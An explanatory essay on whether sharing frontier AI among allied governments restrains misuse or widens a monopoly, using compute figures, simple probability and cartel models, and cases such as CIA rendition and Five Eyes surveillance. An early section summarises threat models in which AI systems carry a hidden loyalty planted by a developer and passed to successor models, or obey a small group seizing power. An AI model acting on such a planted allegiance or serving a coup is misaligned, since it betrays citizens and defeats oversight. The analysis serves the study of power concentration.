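# Does sharing frontier AI among allied governments check power or only widen a monopoly into a club?

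## What is the proposal to share frontier AI with allies, and what is the objection?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now build most of them, which puts most frontier AI within the legal reach of one government, the host state. A number of researchers and company heads have proposed that the United States let a limited group of friendly governments, an allied bloc, examine the systems, use them, or help decide what happens with them. The backers expect military and economic gains. Many also make the political argument that such a powerful technology is safer when no single government holds it. Critics answer that friendly governments would do a poor job of restraining their own bloc, and that outsiders, the countries the bloc does not admit, would face a club of states instead of one.

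On 12 June 2026, the United States showed how much power a host state has over AI developers. The Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, with no exception for allied governments. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company thought the flaw was too narrow to justify a recall.

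### Who has the computing power

Frontier AI sits under one government partly because of law and partly because of hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from researchers at Oxford and some two dozen other institutions, estimates that the leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025. It projects that the leading run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and use a cluster of chips costing over $20 billion. It also estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, or compute, while China has 15% and the European Union 5%.

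The American and Chinese figures come from a sample of large chip clusters as of May 2025, counted by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The clusters that Abecassis and colleagues chart for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 total about 1.4 million "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as the usual yardstick), while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million.

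In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used a different method, tracing chips through customs records, and reached an estimate similar to the older one. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ownership shares can differ from these because an American company can own chips in another country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which could raise that share considerably.

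The allies' own share of compute is probably the more useful number for judging an allied bloc. In the chart by Abecassis and colleagues, the other six G7 countries together have 79,000 H100-equivalents, against 1,079,000 for the United States. If the seven formed a bloc, the United States would supply about 93% of its compute. But the United States depends on others for the chips, almost all of which come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

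A country without its own frontier AI has two poor options, which Abecassis and colleagues call "dependency" and "weakness". It can buy from the United States or China and risk data theft, degraded service or a complete cut-off, or it can hold back and fall behind in productivity, science and arms. Sharing within a bloc therefore appeals to such countries for reasons unrelated to checking anyone's power.

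### Why exclusive access is dangerous

The political argument for sharing starts from power concentration, which means a few people, firms or governments gaining control that others can no longer contest. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how this could happen inside one country. They consider AI that beats top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which was well beyond the systems of the time. They describe three routes to a coup.

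One route is through AI systems with singular loyalty. Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and police to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that replace them might simply obey whoever is in charge, and a mutiny or general strike would then lose most of its power.

Another is secret loyalty, in which the head of an AI company tells the systems that do its research to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models pass the allegiance on to their successors. Eventually a military tests one of these models, finds nothing wrong, and buys it.

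The remaining route is exclusive access, where one actor has AI capabilities far beyond anyone else's. A small group with that lead could design weapons without human engineers who might reveal the plan, or hack the state's own autonomous weapons. It could also work within the ordinary political system, using superhuman advice on campaigning and constitutional loopholes to remove the limits on its power. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in, so the group would not need to defeat the whole army.

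Exclusive access also makes the other two routes easier, because a developer far ahead in AI research can plant a loyalty that no outside auditor knows how to find. Very fast AI progress might also give one country dominance over all the others, and whoever seized that country would then more or less control the world. Foreign governments therefore have a stake in who in Washington can use which AI systems.

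The natural remedy is to let more people use the systems, but some of those people may be terrorists or hostile states. Davidson and colleagues use a matrix to compare coup risk and proliferation risk, depending on who can use a dangerous capability. With a single user, the coup risk is very high, and they advise strongly against it. If nobody has access, preventing a coup depends entirely on the guardrails, the built-in limits on what a model will do, because anyone who gets around them becomes the single user. Making everything public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but it would also give anyone military research tools. So for dangerous capabilities they recommend giving access to several trusted actors, with more than one party monitoring the use.

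Davidson and colleagues include trusted foreign governments among the actors that should get access to frontier AI, though what they should get depends on the capability. The case is clearest for strategy and general intellectual work. If a developer cannot release these capabilities to the public, Davidson and colleagues want it to give its employees and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign officials the same level of access as the head of state. They want cyber capabilities to go first to the people who defend critical systems. They think military capabilities should not spread widely and should be overseen by several government bodies. They would rather governments did not merge AI development into one central project, but if a government does, they would ideally have allied nations among the overseers.

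### Three kinds of sharing

"Sharing" can mean very different arrangements, and people easily argue past one another about it.

With *information access*, a government can learn about a model or test it, but is not free to use it for its own purposes. Britain has this kind of access through the AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The British government learns much about what an American model can do from tests like this, but they do not by themselves allow British agencies to use the model.

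*Capability access* lets a government use the model for its own purposes, either through a service that the developer runs or with its own copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When the Commerce order arrived in June 2026, many allied governments were relying on Mythos to find security flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security. They had access through a service, which a developer can switch off more easily than it can recall a copy of the weights. Four days after the order, Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported from the summit in Évian, in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, that leaders were discussing a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. One purpose was to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's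 *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

*Shared control* means that certain uses need the consent of several governments. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 formally required this for nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain pooled their work on the weapons, and each promised not to use them against a third country unless the other agreed. Davidson and colleagues mention the agreement as a model for distributing decisions about AI. One proposal for frontier AI would give each founding member of an international project part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

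A government can have one of these without the others. An ally with a copy of a model's weights has full capability access but still has no say over what the host state does with its own copy.

### The objection and the reply

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. On 17 June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to the G7 leaders at a closed lunch. Constantin reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) that Canada was in favour and that nothing binding came of it. Belfield argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that a partnership of allied states and companies under American leadership could be more legitimate and less prone to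 misuse than a project led by big technology firms or particular states. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a joint project of democracies that includes the United States, but concedes that its founding members would not represent most of the world's people.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) criticises Amodei's plan as governance by a "closed group of states" and calls for institutions that rivals can join too. Abecassis and colleagues propose that the middle powers build frontier models together, without relying on either the United States or China.

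A check on power is an actor that can learn of a misuse, has reason to oppose it, and can stop it or impose consequences for it. An ally that lacks any one of these does little to restrain the others.

The strongest form of the objection has two parts. The first is that like-minded states do not check one another, because they have no reason to. A bloc admits governments because they agree. The one Amodei proposes would begin with ideologically aligned democracies, which would then defend each other with AI and share the intelligence it gathers. The entry rule screens out the governments most likely to object, and membership gives the rest the same enemies, the same suppliers and a lot to lose by complaining. If the host state turns its systems on a common rival, the other members may well have wanted the same thing. The correlation ρ measures how far the members' decisions move together,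 from 0 when they decide independently to 1 when they always decide alike. The objectors think that ρ among friends is close to 1, and if it were exactly 1, ten governments would restrain misuse no better than one.

The second claim is that a bloc adds harms of its own. One is coordinated misuse, in which several member governments jointly use AI against outsiders, their own citizens or one another's citizens. Ten governments have more data and territory than one, and each can cite the approval of the other nine. The other harm is exclusion. If a single host state refuses to sell, other suppliers can step in, but a bloc can get those suppliers to refuse as well. It would probably also absorb the countries best placed to build an alternative. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, by the count of Abecassis and colleagues,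 who hope to draw many of them into their own partnership. Governments in the American bloc would have less reason to pay for an alternative, and outsiders would lose a possible second source. On this view, sharing strengthens the monopoly by giving the governments most likely to object a stake in it.

Those who favour a bloc reply that friendly governments still compete for trade, fall out over wars and lose elections in different years. A joint misuse has to get past the cabinets, courts, parliaments and newspapers of several countries, and a court judgment or leaked memo in one of them may expose it in all. MacAskill adds two reasons that concern very advanced AI in particular. Each member would fear that the others might disempower it, and so would demand checks and balances before joining. Also, few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats. A single country may be unlucky in its leader,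 but the median leader of a group would have such ambitions only if about half the group did. Supporters are comparing the bloc with a host state that holds the systems alone, where no foreign government has to consent to a misuse or even hear of it.

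## When does giving another government access create a check on misuse?

An ally with access to a frontier model might restrain the host state, stand by while the host state misuses the model, or misuse it too. The ally's situation and the kind of access it gets both affect how likely each outcome is.

### Four conditions for a check

An allied government can check misuse only if it knows the misuse is happening, has a reason to object, can stop or penalize it, and can withstand any retaliation.

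Motive and ability are old ideas in constitutional theory. James Madison argued in *Federalist 51* (1788) that the best protection against one branch of government taking over the powers of the others is to give the officials in each branch the "constitutional means" and "personal motives" to resist. He did not rely on officials being virtuous, since a judge, for example, would defend the courts to protect his or her own power.

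Madison also wrote that if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". An ally whose banks and hospitals rely on an American model to find security flaws is in a similar position, because the United States can retaliate by cutting off the service. Allies lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US order to Anthropic, although the order was not meant to punish them.

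Misuse of power is probably harder to detect with AI than it was in 1788. A legislature that takes power from the courts has to pass a law or ignore a ruling, which everyone can see, but an agency that uses a model in secret may leave traces only in the server operator's logs.

Suppose the host state's intelligence agency uses a frontier model to break into the vote-counting systems of a country outside the bloc, so that a friendly candidate wins. An ally runs one of the data centres involved. If the ally meets all four conditions, its auditors spot the operation in the logs and its government objects. It shuts the data centre down, publishes the evidence, and copes with losing access to the model for a year. The check fails if any one condition is missing:

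- The ally does not know. The agency runs the operation on servers at home, and the ally learns of it years later from a leak.
- The ally has no reason to object. Its foreign ministry wants the same candidate to win, so it reads the auditors' report and files it away.
- The ally cannot act. It knows and it objects, but it has no control over the data centre and no evidence it can publish. It sends a private protest, which the host state ignores.
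- The ally cannot bear retaliation. It could shut the data centre down, but the host state would then switch off the service that protects the ally's power grid. The ally decides to say nothing.

An ally can act as a check only if all four conditions hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up quickly. If each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 24% of the time. Even if each held 90% of the time, the ally would fail as a check about a third of the time.

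Different kinds of sharing help meet different conditions for a check. Information access provides only part of the knowledge an ally needs. A government can learn what a model can do by testing it, but it would need usage logs or inspectors in the data centres to learn what the host state is doing with it. Capability access gives an ally its own experts and tools, and an ally with its own copy of the weights is harder to punish than one that uses a service. Shared control gives an ally the ability to act, and also some knowledge, because the host state has to ask before it goes ahead. An ally's reason to object has to come from its own interests and institutions, because no access arrangement can provide one.

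### When all must agree and when any one can act

Adding a government lowers the risk of misuse under shared control, because every member must consent and the new member can refuse. Under capability access, each government can use the model alone, so adding one raises the risk by creating another government that could misuse it.

A simple model gives a sense of how much. Suppose each of *n* governments would back some particular misuse with probability *p*. With probability ρ, they all follow one shared motive, so either all of them back the misuse or none do. Otherwise each decides independently. (Set up this way, ρ is exactly the statistical correlation between any two governments' decisions.)

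All the governments can end up agreeing in two ways. They may share a motive that favours the misuse, which has probability ρ*p*. Or they may decide independently and all happen to say yes, which has probability (1 − ρ)*p*ⁿ. So the chance that all agree is:

ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*ⁿ

The chance that at least one government is willing starts with the same ρ*p*. If they decide independently, the chance that every one of them refuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and in all other cases someone is willing. So the chance of at least one willing government is:

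ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

In an example with five governments, each has a 20% chance of backing the misuse. If only one of them had the technology, the chance that it would go ahead would be 20%.

| Correlation (ρ) | All five agree (shared control) | At least one is willing (capability access) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

These inputs are illustrative, and 20% is not an estimate of how likely any real government is to misuse AI. Whatever the values of *p* and ρ, requiring every member's consent never makes the misuse more likely than it would be with a sole holder, and letting each member act alone never makes it less likely.

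The objectors are right that a high ρ makes the check nearly useless. At 0.9, requiring the consent of four more governments only lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.18. But a high ρ also removes most of the danger of capability access, where the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.25 as ρ rises to 0.9. If allies think alike, sharing has little effect on how often someone misuses the technology, whichever kind of sharing the bloc chooses. The case against the bloc would then have to rest on the extra harm that several governments can do together, and on what happens to outsiders.

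Under shared control, adding members beyond the second lowers the risk only slightly. With ρ at 0.5, a second government brings the risk down from 0.20 to 0.12, a third brings it to 0.104, and no number of further members can bring it below 0.10. Adding one ally that thinks differently from the first government reduces the risk more than adding several that think like it. When governments share access to capabilities instead, the risk keeps rising as members join, from 0.28 with two governments to 0.44 with five and 0.55 with ten.

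The same bloc can also have a different ρ for different misuses. Allies might feel much the same about a cyberattack on a shared rival, but few of them would gain if a president of the host state used AI to stay in office illegally. Shared control would therefore be a stronger check on the president's misuse than on the cyberattack. How much allied governments differ in practice and how able they are to act against the host state are both empirical questions.

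If the host state threatens retaliation, an ally that cannot withstand it may vote with the host whatever it privately thinks. In the model, this has the same effect as a higher ρ, even if the two governments have little in common.

The check also depends on whether members can physically act alone. If each government has a working copy of the weights and has only promised to consult the others, it can break that promise and go ahead, so the right-hand column is the safer guide. MacAskill's Forethought proposal tries to avoid this by splitting the encrypted weights among the founding members. There are nine founders, so six would have to agree. With *p* still at 0.2, the chance that at least six of nine independent governments would back a misuse is about 0.003. With ρ at 0.5, it is again about 0.10.

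### The unilateralist's curse

A government acting alone can do harm even when its motives are good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which everyone wants what is best for all, but each member can act without the others. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, lowering temperatures for everybody.

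In their model, each agent estimates the value of an initiative with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of *N* agents makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is the formula for capability access with ρ set to zero. When the true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents does about half the time. The initiative goes ahead if the most optimistic estimate is positive, and that estimate tends to be higher when there are more agents.

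Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for such a group to correct itself. Its members can pool their evidence before deciding, or vote and accept the result. They can also become more cautious, because a member who wants to act when all the others hold back has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the benefits is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four agents, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

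All of this assumes that the governments mean well. A government that wants to rig a foreign election will not stop because its allies disapprove. An allied vote would stop it only if the vote were binding and the government could not run the model without approval. Separate national laws would not solve this either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country follows its own law, the country that views an initiative most favorably is the most likely to allow it. If every ally had its own copy of the model, the weakest domestic safeguards would matter most.

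Consent rules also let a single government block something good. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose each of five governments would back a useful application of AI, such as a new cyber defence, with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all five agree only 33% of the time. If their decisions are correlated, with a ρ of 0.5, all five agree 56% of the time. A bloc that required unanimous consent for everything would lose much of the technology's benefit, so the rule suits a short list of dangerous uses much better than routine work.

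One government can also expose a misuse alone, so exposure is more likely when more governments know about it. If each of five governments had an independent 20% chance of revealing a misuse it knew about, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 67%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people cleared to read the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, and if Ellsberg had deferred to them, the public would not have seen the papers.

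*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, defends acting alone in general because of cases like this. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. A bloc does not have to settle this dispute, because it can give all members the logs and the right to publish what they find, and still require joint consent before anyone uses the most dangerous capabilities.

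### How much damage one holder can do

The model covers how often someone misuses the technology but not how much damage follows. This is its most important omission, and correcting it would strengthen the case for capability access. If one of five equal holders misuses the technology, the other four can use their own copies to repair the flaws it would exploit, trace an attack back to it, or strike back, whereas a sole holder faces nobody with comparable systems.

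If five governments each have an independent 20% chance of being willing to misuse the AI, there is a 67% chance that at least one is willing, compared with 20% for a sole holder. If only one misuse follows, sharing still reduces the expected damage as long as that misuse does less than about 30% of the damage a sole holder could do. If every willing government misuses the AI, the expected number of misuses is one, compared with 0.2 for a sole holder, so each would have to do less than a fifth of the damage a sole holder could do.

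Giving another government access could plausibly create a check on cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find the flaws an attacker would exploit. It probably would not create one on engineered viruses, since a single release might be enough for a catastrophe, and the other government's copy would help only if it could produce a treatment or vaccine in time. Sharing that sort of capability among five governments may be more dangerous than leaving it with one.

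For access to create a check, the other holders also have to want to defend the victim. In the model with ρ at 0.5, all five governments would back about 23% of the misuses that at least one of them would back. At 0.9, the figure is 73%. An outsider harmed by a misuse that all five would back can expect no help from inside the bloc, however many of its members have the technology.

It is also generous to assume that the holders are equal, because the United States would supply nearly all of the compute in a G7 bloc, and a copy of the weights is much less useful to a government that lacks the chips to run it at scale.

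### The security cost of more holders

When more governments hold a frontier model, thieves also have more places to steal it from. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson examined the related question of whether the West should merge its attempts to build AGI into one project, or shut down all but the leading one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

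A single project would have fewer security systems for an attacker to defeat, and it would probably get government help in running them. It would also end a race between Western companies that may tempt them to neglect safety. But it might convince China that AGI is worth an all-out effort, which would bring earlier and more serious attempts to steal the weights, and perhaps a faster Chinese programme. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell whether theft would become more or less likely overall. They add that the American government could require strong security from several companies.

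Hadshar and Davidson are somewhat more confident about the effect on power. Rival projects have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's wrongdoing, and competition pushes them to sell good AI to everyone else. A single project would have neither rivals to expose it nor competition pushing it to sell. It could have formal checks and balances, but these would be a matter of policy, and they ask what would stop a powerful enough project from ignoring them. They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress how uncertain they are.

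This conclusion supports having several separate developers more than it supports giving several governments copies of the same model. Part of the security case for separate projects is that each is a less tempting target than one giant project would be. Each copy of a shared model, however, is as valuable to a thief as a sole copy would be, so sharing gives thieves more places to attack and makes none of them less tempting. The bloc also gets less of the benefit of separate developers, since a loyalty hidden in the original would be in every copy.

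The arithmetic for theft is the same as for a willing government. If a thief had a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one holder, five holders with independent defences would face a 23% chance of at least one theft. If one of the five had poor security and a 20% chance, the total would rise to 35%. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they suggest that admitting one careless member could add more risk than admitting several careful ones. The thief would also become an extra holder that never agreed to the bloc's rules.

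The added risk depends on what the members hold. If allies use the model as a service, the weights stay with the developer, and a thief who breaks into an ally's ministry may get login details that the developer can cancel. Keeping a full copy of the weights in each capital is the riskiest option, but it also best protects an ally from being cut off. Arrangements that make an ally more independent of the host state therefore tend to make the weights easier to steal.

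Split weights could ease this conflict. In MacAskill's Forethought proposal, neither a thief who stole one founder's part nor the host state on its own could unlock the model. MacAskill still lists weaker security as a possible drawback of involving more countries. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, which draws on the early satellite consortium, suggests that the project could also keep its membership small, require strong security from the companies it hires, and have member governments help protect the developers in their own countries. Joining might also give members less reason to build their own frontier models and perhaps publish them.

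Splitting the weights mainly protects them in storage. To run the model, the members normally have to put the parts back together, and after that a thief may need to break into only one data centre. The government hosting that data centre might also be able to seize it. MacAskill therefore wants half of the computing power outside the United States and kill switches that the leaders of every founding member can reach.

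## Would allied governments misuse the technology together?

Allied governments are more likely to join in a misuse, or overlook it, when it harms somebody else. The victim could be another member of the bloc, a member's own citizens, or outsiders.

Members have the most reason to object when the victim is another member. If the United States used a frontier model to hack the German chancellery, Germany could have its own experts investigate and could withdraw its cooperation. The other members would also have to consider that they might be targeted next.

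Allied governments may not object if a member uses the shared model to spy on its own journalists, because they lose little by it and diplomats usually leave one another's internal affairs alone. Two members may even gain from surveillance at home, if each gives the other data that the other's own laws forbid it to collect.

People outside the alliance have the least protection, because they have no vote in any member state and the members can share the intelligence or commercial advantage gained by harming them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes writers who hope that a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States will win the AI race, then press everyone else to accept limits on the technology. This might be benign, but the countries under pressure would have little say in the terms.

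### When a few sellers act as one

Economists have long studied when rivals manage to act together. Companies that sell the same product would all gain from keeping the price high, but each could gain more by secretly undercutting the others. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the main difficulty is detecting these secret price cuts. Sellers often cannot see one another's prices, so they watch where customers go. If one firm keeps winning more of its rivals' customers than chance would explain, it has probably cut its price. In Stigler's model, a firm can gain more from secret price cuts when it has more rivals.

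Stigler also pointed out that openness can help a cartel. When a government buys through sealed bids and then publishes them all, the sellers can see who broke their agreement. Monitoring within an AI bloc could have the same drawback. Shared logs would help an ally catch the host state misusing a model, but the host state could also use them to see which ally was quietly refusing to help.

A standard model shows how the number of sellers matters. Suppose *n* firms share a monopoly profit π equally, so that each earns π/*n* per period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. The discount factor δ is how much a dollar next period is worth today. It is lower if firms are impatient or expect the market to disappear. Keeping to the agreement forever is worth:

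π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = (π/*n*)/(1 − δ)

This is at least as good as taking π once if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. If the others need two periods to notice the cheating, the cheat earns π twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ if the others notice after one period | Lowest δ if they notice after two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

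Larger groups therefore need more patience, but not an implausible amount. With yearly periods, a δ of 0.89 corresponds to an interest rate of 12.5%, so nine firms that can borrow at a lower rate could keep their agreement going. Political leaders may be less patient. A prime minister who has a one-in-four chance of losing office each year, and cares only about what happens before then, has a δ of at most 0.75, which is too low for a group of five.

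In experiments, collusion breaks down sooner than the model suggests it must. In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler put participants in markets of two, three, four or five firms. Each participant chose how much to produce and faced the same opponents for 25 rounds, without being able to talk to them. Producing more lowered the price for everybody, so colluding meant producing less. The researchers compared total output with the Nash equilibrium, where each firm produces what is best for itself given what the others produce.

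Some of the pairs colluded by producing less than the equilibrium amount. Groups of three tended to produce about that amount. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced nearly as much as firms would under perfect competition. Taken literally, these results would be reassuring about a bloc with four or more members.

But allied governments talk to one another often. Fonseca and Normann (2012) compared markets of two, four, six and eight sellers, with and without communication. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, most of all in medium-sized ones. Groups that had talked also kept colluding after they could no longer communicate. Having many members is therefore probably a weak safeguard if their officials meet every month.

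The analogy with states also fails in a more basic way. A firm that breaks a cartel gains its rivals' customers, but a government that refuses to join in a misuse usually gains nothing comparable and may lose intelligence or access to an AI model. Governments therefore mostly lack the incentive that breaks up cartels. They can also sign secret agreements and reward one another with unrelated favours, and no competition authority can prosecute them. Finally, the firms in the cartel model are equals, while the United States could punish one ally without much harm to itself.

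Cartel theory fits a bloc's refusal to supply AI to a country better than it fits spying or cyberattacks, because any member with something to sell could profit by supplying that country anyway.

### Whom leaders have to please

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from the people who keep a leader in power. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition may be tens of millions of voters in a large democracy or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

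Leaders can spend money on private rewards for the supporters they need or on public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $1 billion. Split among 1,000 supporters, that is $1 million each, enough to buy a great deal of loyalty, but among 10 million it is only $100 each. If the same money could pay for better policing worth $300 to every citizen, the leader with 10 million supporters would do better to provide it. Leaders who need only a few supporters therefore tend to reward them at everyone else's expense, even if they are no worse as people than other leaders.

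Supporters are also more loyal when the coalition is small relative to the selectorate, the pool of people who could fill its places. A supporter who helps a challenger into power may not get a place in the new coalition, so switching sides puts a lot at risk. That loyalty lets the leader get away with more. An AI bloc could work similarly. If the host state admits five allies and twenty other countries would gladly replace any of them, each of the five will hesitate to complain.

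Suppose the five are Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Their leaders all depend on millions of voters, so a misuse that hurt people across the bloc would be politically damaging. People outside the bloc gain much less from this. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and the six countries together have about 9%. The other 91% are outside all six selectorates, and according to the theory, the six leaders have little reason to spend anything on them.

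Secrecy raises the risk of misuse even inside the bloc. Voters cannot punish a programme they have never heard of, so it may need the support of only a few ministers and agency heads in each country. Adding five governments might then add only a few dozen people whose support is needed, and the host state could reward them with intelligence or contracts.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Intervention and Democracy* (2006), Bueno de Mesquita and Downs used it to explain why foreign military interventions since 1946 had done little for democracy in the target countries, and had often harmed it. They argued that a democratic leader's voters benefit from a foreign government that does what they want, whether or not it answers to its own people. But Clarke and Stone (2008) found a statistical flaw in the theory's original book. When they controlled properly for democracy, much of the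 separate effect of coalition size disappeared. The argument about outsiders holds up fairly well against this criticism, because it depends only on leaders caring most about the people who can remove them.

### The CIA's rendition programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA seized terrorism suspects around the world and moved them, without legal process, to secret prisons or to countries that practised torture. This practice, known as extraordinary rendition, is probably the best-documented case of many governments helping one powerful state to break the law.

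In *Globalizing Torture* (2013), the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, counted 136 known victims of the CIA's secret detention and rendition program and 54 foreign governments that took part. Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Thailand hosted secret prisons. Others captured or questioned suspects, supplied intelligence, or let CIA flights use their airports. The 54 include Britain, Canada, Germany and Italy, which leaves France and Japan as the only other G7 countries not on the list.

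The figure of 54 gives equal weight to a government that ran a prison and one that let an aircraft refuel, and some officials may not have known who was on board. It also covers only participation that had come to light. The list includes Syria and Iran, so not all the participants were American allies.

In *Security-Civil Liberties Trade-offs* (2019), Rebecca Cordell examined statistically which states took part in American extraordinary rendition. She argued that the United States screened potential partners for their views on how far security should override civil liberties, because governments that already agreed with it would be easier to win over and less likely to refuse. Using countries' records on human rights at the United Nations, she found that those with preferences closer to America's were more likely to participate.

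The average ally's reluctance is an unreliable check on misuse, because the host state can ask willing allies to take part and avoid the rest. The partners in any particular misuse will therefore agree with one another more than the bloc as a whole does. France's absence from the list did not stop the programme. A reluctant member can stop a misuse only if the others need something from it, such as its consent or its data centres.

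Most victims were citizens of countries outside any likely AI bloc, but a few were citizens of close allies. In 2002, American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, in New York and sent him to Syria, where jailers tortured him. Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him. Canada apologised in 2007 and paid him C$10.5 million.

The CIA also held Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, for months in Afghanistan after mistaking him for someone else. Dana Priest reported in *The Washington Post* in 2005 that the American ambassador had told Germany's interior minister about the mistake in May 2004 and asked the German government to keep quiet, even if el-Masri went public. An ally can therefore know about a wrong done to its own citizen and still help conceal it, at least for a time.

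### Surveillance by the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose signals intelligence agencies have shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War. The partners have generally understood that they would not target one another's citizens. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that this protection had gaps.

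James Ball reported in *The Guardian* that the NSA once had to remove British phone numbers and email addresses from data it had collected incidentally. In 2007, Britain agreed to let the NSA keep and analyse them. Ball also described a 2005 draft NSA memo that set out a procedure for spying on citizens of partner countries even when their governments had refused permission. It is unclear whether the agency ever adopted the procedure.

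The partners took different positions on sharing their own citizens' data. According to notes from a 2008 meeting, which *The Guardian* also published, Australia's agency was willing to share bulk metadata, including data about Australians, as long as nobody intended to target an Australian. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Canada's agency considered such sharing too risky at the time because it had to protect Canadians' identities.

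Sharing among allies gives a government a way around its own laws that it would not have alone. National laws usually protect citizens and residents much better than foreigners abroad. If British law bars the government from collecting certain data on a person in London, an American agency may be free to collect the data and pass it on. With frontier AI, the agency could also analyze the data, running a model over millions of messages and returning only a list of names.

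In February 2015, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against Britain's intelligence agencies, found that the rules for receiving data from two NSA programmes, Prism and Upstream, had breached human rights law because the government had kept the safeguards secret. The tribunal held that the arrangement had become lawful once the government revealed more about the safeguards in late 2014, during the case.

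The case supports the conclusion that two democracies exchanged private communications for years under rules that their citizens could not read. Those rules became public only because of a leak and a lawsuit. The ruling did not establish that British agencies had used the Americans to dodge British law. A parliamentary committee had investigated that allegation in 2013, in connection with Prism, and called it unfounded.

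Being an ally did not reliably protect governments either. In 2013, Germany protested angrily after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, as one would expect from a member that was itself the victim. But in 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had let the NSA use Danish internet cables to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway, all allies of Denmark. A member may therefore help the host state misuse the technology against another member if it values its relationship with the host state more and expects nobody to find out.

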